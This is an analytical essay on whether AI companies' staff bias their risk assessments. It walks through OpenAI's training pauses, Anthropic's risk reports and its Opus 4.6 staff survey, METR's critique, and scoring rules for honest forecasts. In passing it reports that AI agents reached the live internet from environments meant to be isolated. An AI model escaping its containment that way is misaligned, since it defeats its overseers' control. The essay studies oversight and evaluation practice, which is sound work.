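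The company made other decisions around that time that delayed its work. In August it paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In September another model reached the live internet from an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

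The tests stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This counts against the simplest form of the suspicion, that commercial pressure leads OpenAI's staff to always report risks low enough for a release to go ahead.

A company's decision to shelve a model doesn't show that its testers' assessment was unbiased. Suppose the company will release a model only if the model oversteps its instructions in no more than 2% of tasks. The testers believe the figure is 10% but report 6%. The company shelves the model, and the assessment looks honest to outsiders. A downward bias changes the decision only when the true rate is above the limit but fairly close to it.

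Delaying the product may also have served OpenAI's commercial interest, since another accident after the Hugging Face breach could have hurt the company more than a late product. It's unclear whether the people who wanted the delay were acting against that interest or protecting it over the longer term. Outsiders also can't see when a release went ahead because nobody reported a slightly higher estimate that would have stopped it.

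In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low", the rating it gave in February, to "low". Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it chose the higher rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Thezvi finds some of Anthropic's arguments weak, but agrees that the uncertainty alone justifies "low", even for a reader who accepts most of them.

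A company whose staff wanted only to reassure people would be unlikely to have made this decision, which was also "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides, as The Next Web reported. This detail comes from a review of the draft report that Anthropic commissioned from one of its own models, Mythos 5. The company gave the model access to internal documents and chat channels, and published the review with its criticisms, including that part of the report was more reassuring than the full record justified.

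Giving the higher risk rating hurt the company less than shelving a product would have. Anthropic's policy doesn't make a release depend automatically on whether the risk is low or very low, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer weigh the risks against the benefits. A company with a reputation for caution may also gain from appearing frank. Nobody can check later whether a rating of "low" was right unless the assessor attaches a probability to it.

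Anthropic also corrected an earlier risk rating, and now thinks the risk at the time was low rather than very low. Its February report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. For eleven months, the filters that stop the models from helping with biological weapons did not cover these platforms, and about 50,000 people had access. A later search found no clearly concerning misuse.

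The February rating therefore erred in the direction that suited the company. Strategic bias could produce such an error, but the assessors apparently hadn't thought of the platforms as a source of risk, so they could have been sincere. If Anthropic kept correcting errors that had suited it over many reports, that would be better evidence of bias, although it still wouldn't show whether the bias was strategic or wishful thinking.

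### What a proper test would need

To test for strategic bias, a researcher would need employees' individual forecasts, which could be anonymous as long as she could link each person's forecasts over time. Before they knew the answer, the employees would have to give probabilities, such as a 30% chance that the next model will cross a given threshold within six months. She would also need to know what each person wanted the company to do. She could ask them before the tests began, or look at who had argued for delay in earlier decisions.

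She would then compare the forecasts with what happened. Catastrophes are too rare to use for this, but she could check whether the next model crossed a threshold, provided that someone other than the forecasters decides whether it did. Later attempts to get more capability out of the same model would show whether the first assessors had underestimated it.

Finally, she would want to compare the same person's forecasts with and without the right to decide. The chair of OpenAI's advisory group settles the group's decisions when necessary, and OpenAI expects the chair to change from time to time. But the leaders choose the chair, and they may choose someone whose recent assessments they liked. At Anthropic, final approval passes to the board and the trust when a report relies heavily on the risk that other companies already create. The staff who draft the report can influence whether it does,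 so this isn't a clean comparison either.

If losing the right to decide shifts a person's estimate by 10 percentage points, and estimates vary by about 20 points for other reasons, the researcher would need roughly 63 independent forecasts made with that right and 63 made without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. Ten colleagues' forecasts of the same model would not be independent, because a surprising result could make them all wrong together, so the data would have to cover many models.

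No AI company appears to have published data like this. Anthropic's procedures probably generate some of it, since the chief executive and the board receive colleagues' comments on each Risk Report, and at least 200 employees see the final report without redactions. Outsiders can't easily collect it. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo Research and three other groups began assessing OpenAI's safety work from inside the company in November 2026, and if an employee contacts Apollo without OpenAI's prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The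 closest thing to individual forecasts that a company has published is Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6.

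## The staff survey behind Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to judge whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. This was its capability threshold for AI research at the time. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, meeting the threshold would require working competently on long projects, not just doing most of the short tasks such a researcher handles.

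Anthropic had built automated tests to rule out models that clearly couldn't do a researcher's job, and Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one test, a model has to make code run faster, and Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up represents about 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with Anthropic's standard tools and 427-fold with experimental ones. On a set of scaled-down research projects, it scored 0.61, and only a score below 0.60 would have ruled it out with confidence. It failed some other tests. For example, when writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, it passed 66% of the harder checks, below the 90% threshold.

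A model can pass such tests and still be unable to do the job, so the results no longer settled the question. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It also looked at how employees used its coding tool, and found a significant number of real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Anthropic concluded that the model could not do the job, but called this conclusion "more tenuous than for any previous model".

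### How five answers became none

Anthropic asked the 16 respondents whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their area within three months. It told them to assume modest improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model run programs, keep notes and work through a long task.

| First answer | Number of people |
|---|---|
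| Unlikely within three months (under 50%) | 11 |
| Likely with three months of improvements | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed to contradict this one. Some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, or said it had made them only slightly more productive. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

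The system card includes both the first answers and the follow-up. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, gives only the final result: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It refers readers to the system card, but anyone who read only the Risk Report wouldn't know that nearly a third of the staff had first answered differently.

The final result was also slightly wrong. Anthropic later gave more details to METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do. METR (2026) reported in May that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and that Anthropic had counted this person as a no. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, four of them after a follow-up, and one didn't directly answer.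 METR expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report.

Anthropic may not have needed the follow-up to reach its conclusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model, describes a rule set in advance. Anthropic would rule the model out if fewer than half of the participants thought it could completely automate a junior researcher and the median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold. The first answers about Opus 4.6 meet both conditions, since only 5 of 16 were positive and the median participant felt twice as productive. It therefore seems unlikely that anyone contacted the five to reverse a failing result.

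Anthropic set no such rule for Opus 4.6. It broadly expected that a model over the threshold would get many positive answers from staff in most or all research areas. Five positive answers are much less reassuring than none, but without a number fixed beforehand, nobody could say how many would have been too many.

### Checking only the high answers

Anthropic had good reason to ask about contradictory answers, but it contacted only people who rated the model highly. This can distort the count even if every conversation is fair. Suppose two of the five people who gave high ratings and two of the eleven who gave low ratings misread the question and meant the opposite. Correcting only the high ratings would reduce their number from five to three, while correcting both groups would leave it at five.

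| | High answers | Low answers |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 | 11 |
| After checking only the high answers | 3 | 13 |
| After checking all the answers | 5 | 11 |

If Anthropic checks only the high answers, two people switch to "unlikely" and the count of high answers falls from five to three. If it checks everyone, two other people also switch from "unlikely" to a high answer, so the count stays at five.

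Low answers could easily be misreadings too. A respondent might overlook the three months of improvements and judge the model as it is today, or compare it with a more senior colleague. If respondents in both groups misread the question at the same rate, the first count would be too low, because there were more than twice as many low answers as high ones. At a rate of 20%, one high answer and about two low ones would be wrong, so the correct count would be about six.

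Anthropic could instead have contacted everyone whose answers contradicted each other. Participants' estimates of how much the model increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. If someone thinks the model makes her eight times as productive but doubts that it could replace a beginner, she may have a good explanation, and it would be worth asking her for it. The published results don't show how the person who estimated 700% answered the main question.

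METR also thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It read Anthropic's summaries of the five follow-up conversations but didn't see the conversations themselves. It found no reason in the summaries to think that anyone had felt strong pressure.

### METR's criticisms

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) has three grades of criticism. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the conclusion. A critical issue would probably overturn it. METR found no critical issues. The table lists its criticisms of the survey, with the likely effect of each on the result.

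| Criticism | METR's rating | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest possible answer covers everything from 0 to 50% | Significant | Hides how likely people thought it was |
| People may judge AI's effect on their own work badly | Significant | Could raise or lower the count |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Significant | Lowers the count |
| The title, introduction and wording hint at a rule-out | Minor | Lowers the count |
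| Anthropic followed up only on high answers | Minor | Lowers the count |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor | Makes the result less precise |

The wide lowest option seems the most serious problem. Anthropic would have got the same result whether all 16 people believed the chance was 1% or 40%. A company should presumably prepare differently for a 40% chance of an automated researcher within three months than for a 1% chance. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", for chances below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

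Someone near the 50% line could also cross it by shading her estimate slightly, and the results wouldn't show how close she was.

Anthropic described the survey to participants as "one of our main inputs" for deciding whether the model needed the next level of safeguards, and named that level in the title. METR didn't think it was inappropriate to mention the survey's purpose, but thought the title and introduction might make employees somewhat more likely to give answers that favored a rule-out. The main question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Employees who wanted to influence the decision could tell from the introduction that their answers mattered, and those who wanted to agree with their superiors could tell from the table's heading what Anthropic expected.

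A sample of 16 is small even if everyone answers honestly. If the 16 had been a random sample and none of them had thought a replacement likely, then at the usual 95% confidence level, as many as 17% of all technical staff could still have thought so. With five high answers, the share could have been anywhere from about 11% to 59%. These weren't random samples, and the accuracy of the answers matters more than how many employees share them. But the question was about each participant's own area, and some areas may have had only one or two participants.

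METR's other significant criticisms concern what Anthropic concluded from the survey. METR argued that even if no model can replace a researcher, models could run all the experiments and analyze the results while people choose the direction. This could speed up AI progress enormously and create the same risks as a model that could replace a researcher. Anthropic also assumed that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous kinds of research, such as work on weapons. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

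### METR's agreement and the terms of its review

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this partly on its own tests of the model and partly on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated any of the sciences relevant to the risk. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the Risk Report.

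Months of public use suggest that the staff's final answers were right, but Anthropic didn't have that evidence in February, and it doesn't show that the survey was a good way to find out. The forecast was also conditional on three months of work on tools and scaffolding, so if nobody did that work, the model's failure to replace anyone wouldn't prove the forecast wrong.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication so that it could remove sensitive information. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR could have disclosed any redactions. But Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication of the review. METR disclosed this right and hopes to eliminate it from future agreements.

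The veto didn't stop METR from publishing its view that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly that it was doing the review, so suppressing the review would have been hard to hide. But a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish may soften a few sentences, and outsiders can't tell whether METR did.

METR published two versions. In the updated version, METR accounts for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so it no longer lists the missing answer as a separate issue. METR recommends the original, which covers the Risk Report as Anthropic first published it.

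### Which motive could explain the answers?

Employees had a reason to answer "unlikely" if they wanted Opus 4.6 released on time and "likely" if they wanted a delay. Nobody has published what any of the 16 participants wanted Anthropic to do, so the survey can't show that their answers were strategically biased.

They also had little to gain by slanting their answers. A sabotage risk report was due whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and Anthropic was already releasing Opus 4.6 with the security that crossing it would have required. Even if all 16 had answered "already possible", Anthropic could probably have released the model on similar terms. Employees may not have known this, though, and a survey about the next level of safeguards may have seemed more consequential than it was.

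Conformity fits the design of the survey better. In Prendergast's theory, employees who get a hint of the boss's view may shade their reports towards it, and the survey gave such a hint in its heading about capabilities that Anthropic didn't expect to see. The answers also weren't anonymous, since Anthropic messaged the five people who gave high ones. But those five, out of 16, gave high answers despite the hint, so its effect can't have been very strong. They later changed their answers, perhaps to conform, but they would also have done so if they had misunderstood the question.

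The staff who ran the survey had more influence on the final count than any participant. They chose the options and the wording, decided whom to contact, and summarized the results. They also drew participants for the Opus 4.6 survey from a wider range of roles, whereas most participants in the Opus 4.5 survey had been among the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool. The new group estimated a mean productivity boost of 152%, compared with 220% in the earlier survey, although the median was 100% both times.

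Anthropic explained that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but that people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do. This is a sensible reason to survey a mixed group. Most of the other choices also have ordinary explanations, such as haste or inexperience with surveys. Several of those choices made a low count more likely. We'd expect this if the organizers wanted a rule-out, but also if they sincerely expected one and didn't look hard for mistakes that made the count too low.

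Anthropic could have tested whether the wording affected the answers by giving half of the participants a neutral version, without the title or the heading about expectations. If the original wording cut the share of high answers from 30% to 10%, the test would need about 60 people per version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With eight people per version, it would almost certainly fail to detect it.

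### Could the staff simply have been wrong?

People can misjudge how much AI helps them even when they don't favor a particular decision. In a 2025 randomized trial by METR, experienced open-source developers overestimated how much AI tools sped up their work. METR cites the trial as a reason to doubt that employees can accurately answer surveys about AI's effect on their work.

The developers in the trial used tools from early 2025, so the size of their error is weak evidence about people working with Opus 4.6 a year later. The trial is still a good reason not to treat impressions of speed as measurements, and more recent evidence supports the same caution. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how much AI increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated the increase at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.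 METR suspects that some of these estimates are too high, especially the highest ones, because an early look at people's public output didn't seem to match them. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier findings.

If Anthropic's staff made the same kind of mistake, they overrated Opus 4.6. The five high answers would then be more suspect than the eleven low ones, and the rule-out would be safer than the survey suggests. Honest error of this kind is a better defense of Anthropic's one-sided follow-up than the contradictions are, though Anthropic didn't offer it.

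But the main question was what the model could do with three months of better tools, and people may underestimate that. METR particularly doubted that employees could judge the upper limits of models they hadn't used much. In the code-speed test, experimental scaffolding more than doubled Opus 4.6's best result, and a participant who had used only the standard setup might not have expected such a large gain. Some of the use before the survey was also of versions from earlier in the model's training.

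Participants found that the model lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it got new information, and lost track of context in large codebases. Several thought it had enough "raw power" for entry-level work and sometimes finished a week's tasks in less than a day with some help. Some thought it would already meet the threshold with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. That view is compatible with answering "unlikely" only if they expected such scaffolding to take more than three months or more than modest effort.

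Honest error and conformity can occur together. A participant who isn't sure whether the chance is 40% or 60% may lean towards the answer her employer seems to expect without feeling dishonest, and even a slight lean can move her answer across the 50% line.

### The survey for Mythos Preview

Anthropic surveyed its staff again for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. It describes the results in that model's system card, along with a larger change in how it reached its conclusion.

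| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18, mostly heavy users | 16, from a wider range of roles | 18 |
| Thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher | 0 | 2 at first | 1 |
| Thought it might within three months | Not asked | 3 at first | 4 |
| Follow-up | None reported | With the five who gave high answers | None |
| Typical productivity estimate | 2 times (median) | 2 times (median) | About 4 times (geometric mean) |
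| Role in the decision | One of several inputs | Main basis | Supporting evidence |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Participants in the Opus 4.5 survey spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work, and Anthropic asked them only whether it could completely automate a junior researcher now. Two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats. The four people in the Mythos Preview survey who thought a replacement was possible within three months gave it a 50% chance.

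This time Anthropic kept the first answers, though it suspected that the numbers would have fallen after a clarifying conversation, as they had for Opus 4.6. They probably would have fallen if Anthropic had again contacted only the people who gave high answers. The earlier drop doesn't show what would have happened if it had contacted everyone.

Anthropic described the results as consistent with Mythos Preview not being a drop-in replacement for a researcher. Zvi objects in *Claude Mythos* that the important question is whether the results are inconsistent with the model being one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that at least 13 of 18 people would doubt the model if it couldn't replace a researcher, and a 60% chance if it could. That result would be consistent with both possibilities. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that the model can't replace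 a researcher at only 60%.

The threshold had also changed. A model now crossed it by replacing Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost, or by dramatically speeding up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Even 18 positive answers about entry-level researchers wouldn't have shown that a model could do either. The productivity estimates had become more relevant because they bear on the pace of progress.

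Anthropic argued that a fourfold boost to productivity was far from enough to double the pace, because research also needs computing power and extra effort brings diminishing returns. It estimated that the boost would have to be roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold. As an illustration, if the pace rises with a fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's estimate implies a power of about 0.19, and a fourfold boost would raise the pace by about 30%. If employees had overestimated and the real boost was twofold, the pace would rise by about 14%. But if the power were 0.5, a fourfold boost would double the pace and the model would cross the threshold.

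The assumption about how productivity turns into progress therefore matters much more than the survey. A few specialists presumably chose it, and the system card gives only their conclusion. An employee who wanted to influence the rule-out would have more effect by skewing that assumption than by skewing her survey answers.

Anthropic's measurements suggested that its models had been improving faster in the period before Mythos Preview, by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the starting point. It attributed the acceleration to human research, partly because the researchers responsible said in interviews that AI hadn't helped them significantly. They knew the work best, but they may also have wanted credit for it, which could lead them to understate AI's contribution even if they didn't care about the release. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail about the research but withheld that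 detail from the public because it was sensitive.

Employees sometimes erred in the opposite direction. In the first weeks of internal use, some claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic checked each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. It acknowledged that checking only positive claims had introduced some selection bias, because contributions that employees had missed or underrated would not have come up.

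Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on its experience using the model every day. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares the final decision with the chief executive, talked with employees, watched them work, and judged from this that the model wasn't close to replacing them. Anthropic called this an informed judgment but acknowledged that its basis was hard to show to outsiders. It was also less confident in this rule-out than in any earlier one.

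An officer who makes her own assessment doesn't need to mislead anyone to get the decision she prefers, though wishful thinking may still bias her. Her employees can still influence her in conversation instead of through a survey, but then a group like METR has no set of answers to examine.

### After Mythos Preview

In February, Zvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model but that the company's assessment process was breaking down. He didn't expect the process to give the right answer reliably for Opus 5.

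When Claude Opus 5 came out in July, Anthropic could simply compare it with Claude Fable 5, which was already available to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5. If Fable 5 hasn't crossed a threshold, Opus 5 probably hasn't either, and Anthropic doesn't need to ask employees for a new forecast. However, any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 would carry over, and Opus 5 could still be better at research without being more capable overall.

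Outside review would help catch such mistakes, as METR's review did when it revealed the missing answer. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August 2026 Risk Report but hadn't. thezvi would at least request one for the next report.

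## Ways to get honest forecasts from interested advisers

Paying for accuracy can get an honest forecast from an adviser who cares only about the money. Economists call the payment a proper scoring rule if such an adviser does best by reporting his true belief. It may fail if the adviser also cares about the decision, as in Boutilier's example of a weather forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall where the mayor might hold her ceremony.

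### Why paying for accuracy isn't enough

Suppose the mayor will rent the hall if the forecast chance of rain reaches 40%, and the forecaster believes it is 30%. Boutilier works with general formulas, so the numbers here are only an illustration. The mayor pays a quadratic score on a $100 scale:

payment = 100 × (1 − (x − r)²)

Here r is the probability he reports, and x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If he believes the probability is p, he expects to receive

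100 × (1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²)

He can't change p(1 − p), so he earns most by setting r equal to p. A false report costs him $100 × (r − p)² on average, so reporting 40% instead of 30% costs $100 × (0.40 − 0.30)² = $1. If a booking at the hall is worth more than $1 to him, he gains by lying.

The mayor could raise the stake. If the booking is worth $50 to the forecaster, a stake above $5,000 makes this lie unprofitable. But if he believes the chance is 39%, he has to move his report by only one point, and deterring him takes a stake above $500,000. Whatever the stake, a forecaster whose belief is close enough to the threshold gains by moving his report across it.

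### Compensating the forecaster

Boutilier's solution is to pay for the conflict of interest as well as for accuracy. He proves that the forecaster does best by being honest if and only if the payment and the private benefit add up to a proper scoring rule:

payment = proper score − private benefit

The mayor could pay the quadratic score and deduct $50 whenever she rents the hall. The forecaster would gain $50 through his relative and lose $50 from the mayor, so the venue would no longer matter to him. Adding the same amount to every payment doesn't change which report is best for him, so she could also add $50 to each. He would then get the score alone if she rents the hall, and the score plus $50 if the ceremony stays in the park, which in effect compensates him for the benefit he gave up by being honest.

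| Report | Venue | Expected score | Compensation | Private benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (honest) | Park | $79 | $50 | $0 | $129 |
| 40% | Hall | $78 | $0 | $50 | $128 |

Without the compensation, he would expect $79 from honesty and $128 from lying.

Deducting money would cost the mayor less, but the adviser might then refuse to forecast. If the booking were worth $90 to him, an honest forecast of 30% would leave him with $79, so he would do better to say nothing if he thought she would rent the hall anyway.

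Compensation rewards the forecaster for having a relative in the banquet business and gives him a reason to overstate what the booking is worth. It also gets expensive with a committee, because Boutilier finds that when several interested experts revise a forecast in turn, the compensation generally grows in proportion to their number. He advises decision makers to choose experts who want the same outcome they do, or whose stake is small compared with the decision maker's. An employer may also be able to require a forecast from staff who would rather not give one.

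### When the mayor can only guess the benefit

Suppose the mayor knows only that the booking is worth between $40 and $60 to the forecaster, and compensates him $50. If it's worth $60, he can still gain $10 by getting the ceremony moved indoors. On a $100 scale, that $10 covers the expected penalty for misreporting by up to √(10/100), or about 32 percentage points. On a $10,000 scale, it covers the penalty for only about 3 points, but his pay could then vary by thousands of dollars depending on the weather.

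Boutilier gives general limits on how much the forecaster can gain by misreporting. If the mayor knows each of his possible benefits to within a range of width δ, the gain is at most 2δ. The worst case is when she overestimates his benefit from one venue and underestimates his benefit from the other. If she always uses the same point in each range, such as the midpoint, the limit falls to δ.

The mayor's loss is limited too. When the score is steep enough, the forecaster gains from lying only if his belief is close to the threshold, where the mayor is nearly indifferent between the venues. Boutilier therefore suggests making the score steepest around the thresholds that matter. A company that holds a model back at a 10% risk should penalize an assessor heavily for saying 9% when he believes 11%. The penalty for saying 60% when he believes 62% can be much smaller, because the company would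 hold the model back either way.

The mayor could also keep her threshold secret. The forecaster would have less reason to lie if he didn't know which report would move the ceremony, but he would still lie if he could guess the threshold well enough. AI companies publish their capability thresholds so that outsiders can hold them to their promises, which outsiders couldn't do if the thresholds were secret.

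### Outcomes that are rare, distant or changed by the decision

The mayor finds out within days whether it rained, but a company that paid its staff for accurate forecasts of catastrophe might never learn anything useful. Suppose an assessor believes a release carries a 1% chance of catastrophe and reports 0.1%. Under a quadratic score, the lie costs him on average 0.009² = 0.000081 of the stake, which is less than a cent on a $100 scale. Deterring the shareholder who stood to gain $60,000 from an on-time release would require a stake of about $740 million. Other scoring rules punish this kind of error more heavily, but after a real catastrophe the company might be unable to pay or penalize anyone.

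Distant outcomes also weaken the incentive, because an assessor who expects to change jobs in two years won't care much about a payment due in five.

The decision may also determine which outcomes anyone sees. Boutilier's mayor avoids this problem because her choice of venue doesn't affect the weather, but a company's choice does affect what happens. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious break-in if the company releases a model as it is, and a 2% chance if it first adds safeguards. The company adds them and no break-in follows. Scoring him on the 20% would punish him for a useful warning. Scoring him only on the 2% would be fairer, but then he could have said 50% for the release without safeguards and nobody could check it.

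A forecast can directly change its own outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives the example of people who hear a forecast of high inflation and rush to buy things, which raises prices. In one version of the model, the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose it moves a fifth of the way. A forecaster paid by a quadratic score, which is meant to make him honest, then does best by reporting about 77% when the probability starts at 70%, and about 23% when it starts at 30%. He has a reason to exaggerate even though he has no interest in any decision, because exaggerating makes the outcome easier to predict.

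Extreme forecasts can also make themselves less accurate. If a forecaster says that a candidate is almost certain to win, her supporters may stay at home and make the election closer. In Chan's model, the forecaster reports a probability closer to 50% than the one he believes. Chan proves that every strictly proper scoring rule fails to produce honest forecasts in both versions, except at special values such as a starting probability of 50%.

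Chan's alternative is a fixed salary with a penalty if an audit finds a misreport. This works if honest forecasters are never penalized and bigger lies are more likely to be caught. But the auditor has to find out what the forecaster believed, and Chan accepts that a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one. Internal documents could help, for example if an assessor writes to a colleague that the chance is "probably 12%" and then reports 9%. Chan's model also leaves out any private benefit the forecaster gets from the decision, which the expected penalty would have to outweigh.

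### Paying central bankers for accurate forecasts

Gersbach and Hahn (2012), in *Inflation Forecast Contracts*, propose cutting a central banker's pay when inflation misses his own forecast. They cite Tillmann's FOMC study as evidence that officials use forecasts strategically. But their model does not show that the penalty would remedy strategic bias in advisers' forecasts, because their central banker also sets policy and can protect his pay by making his forecast come true.

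Suppose an oil shock pushes up prices, and the central banker forecasts low inflation for next year. People know that under his contract he will lose money if he lets inflation exceed the forecast, so they expect low inflation, which helps to hold prices down today. Without the contract, his forecast would not affect their expectations. Under Gersbach and Hahn's main assumptions, the best contract penalizes a missed forecast about seven times as heavily as society weighs an equal miss of its inflation target. It achieves about 86% of the benefit he could get by binding himself perfectly to future policy. But production fluctuates more, because he tries to keep unexpected shocks from affecting inflation. These results come from simulations, not from a central bank that has tried the contract.

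The contract makes a promise credible, which is different from getting an adviser to reveal what she believes. Gersbach and Hahn point out that the forecasts in their model aren't those a good statistician would make. A regional president without a vote can't steer inflation towards her forecast, so for her the contract would be an ordinary payment for accuracy, with the same weakness as the mayor's.

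Using the same contract in an AI company could backfire. If a team earns a bonus for correctly forecasting that a model won't reach a capability threshold, and the same team runs the tests, it can protect the bonus by testing less thoroughly. Whoever decides whether the forecast came true should not share in the payment.

### Changing what the adviser reports

Some easier measures don't require anyone to know what the adviser stands to gain. One is to ask her separately for her forecast and her preferred action. An adviser who can argue openly for a rate rise has less need to distort her inflation forecast to support it, and readers can see in which direction her forecast might be biased. FOMC participants already submit both, although nobody seems to have tested whether this makes their inflation forecasts more honest. The practice can also hurt sincere advisers, because colleagues who know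 that someone wants higher rates may discount her inflation forecast, even when the forecast is the reason she wants them.

An organization can also tell its advisers which policy to assume. If a hawk and a dove both forecast inflation with interest rates unchanged, neither can explain a high or low number by pointing to a different assumption. Asking both for a second forecast, with rates half a point higher, would show whether they disagree about the economy or about the effect of policy. But the committee may follow neither path, which leaves no outcome to score the forecasts against. Advisers may also find an assumed path so unlikely that they don't think hard about it.

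For an AI company, fixing the assumptions means writing down the safeguards, the kind of release and the attacker's resources before anyone estimates the risk. For example, if the company specifies that an attacker makes ten tries, an assessor can't lower the estimate by assuming only one. He may argue about the specification instead, but his colleagues can see him do it.

Some advisers don't have a single number in mind. An assessor may think that the chance of crossing a threshold lies somewhere between 5% and 20%. If the company acts at 10%, he can report whichever end suits him without feeling that he has lied. Asking for the whole range would expose this choice. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, show how to reward people for reporting such ranges truthfully. The decision maker must tell the forecaster how likely she is to use each method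 of turning a range into a decision, such as taking its average or its worst case, but not which one she will use, so that he can't tailor his range to it. The result covers only forecasters who want a good score and don't also care about the decision.

### Medians and their limits

An extreme report has less influence on a group's median than on its mean. Suppose seven officials believe that inflation will be 2.8%, 2.9%, 3.0%, 3.0%, 3.1%, 3.2% and 3.3%.

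| What they report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 3.04% | 3.0% |
| The official who believes 3.3% writes 4.3% | 3.19% | 3.0% |
| The official who believes 2.9% writes 4.3% | 3.24% | 3.1% |
| Everyone adds 0.2 points | 3.24% | 3.2% |

An official whose forecast is already above the group's median can't raise the median by exaggerating, and one whose forecast is below it can raise it only as far as the next forecast up. The median gives no protection when most of the group leans the same way, as employees who all own shares in their company might.

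Ignoring extreme forecasts also throws information away. When averaged, the FOMC forecasts that the Federal Reserve trimmed in the 1990s were usually more accurate than the rest. Ignoring extremes could be worse in risk assessment, where one engineer may have noticed a flaw that everyone else missed. If fifteen people put the chance of a serious failure at 1% and she puts it at 60%, the median is 1%. Executives should also see the individual estimates and ask her why hers is so high.

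### Keeping the forecasts

If an organization records each adviser's forecasts, it can later check whether her errors always favor the policy she wants. An adviser who expects this check risks more by exaggerating.

Annual inflation provides too few outcomes for the check to work quickly. Suppose a hawk adds 0.2 points to every forecast and her forecasts typically miss by 0.5 points for honest reasons. An 80% chance of detecting her bias would require about 49 independent outcomes, or about half a century of annual inflation figures. The Federal Reserve also waits ten years before it releases names, so the public learns about an exaggeration long after the decision it might have influenced. Questions that resolve within weeks, such as whether a model will pass a particular test after further tuning, would build up a record much faster.

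People may use an adviser's track record poorly. In an experiment, McMahon and Rholes (2023), *Building Central Bank Credibility*, found that a central bank's past accuracy affected how far participants relied on its forecasts, but less sharply than theory predicts, and that participants gave too much weight to recent performance. A hawk who had exaggerated for years might therefore win back her colleagues' trust with one good forecast. A written score covering all her forecasts would be harder to overlook than her colleagues' impressions of them.

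Scoring forecasts can encourage herding or anti-herding, because advisers care about their records. Employees might also be reluctant to write down a 10% chance of disaster if they thought a court could read it later.

### Using forecasters with no stake

Someone who doesn't care about the decision has no reason to bias the forecast. The record of Chile's and Canada's budget forecasts is the best evidence for using such forecasters, though it isn't conclusive.

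Replacing an interested insider with an honest outsider can make decisions worse, because outsiders often know less. Suppose an insider adds 0.2 points to her forecast and otherwise typically misses by 0.3 points. Her typical total error is √(0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.36 points, so she is still more accurate than an honest outsider who typically misses by 0.5 points. An organization can benefit from both the insider's knowledge and the outsider's honesty by giving the outsider the insider's evidence, which is roughly what AI companies have promised to do.

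### Better staff surveys

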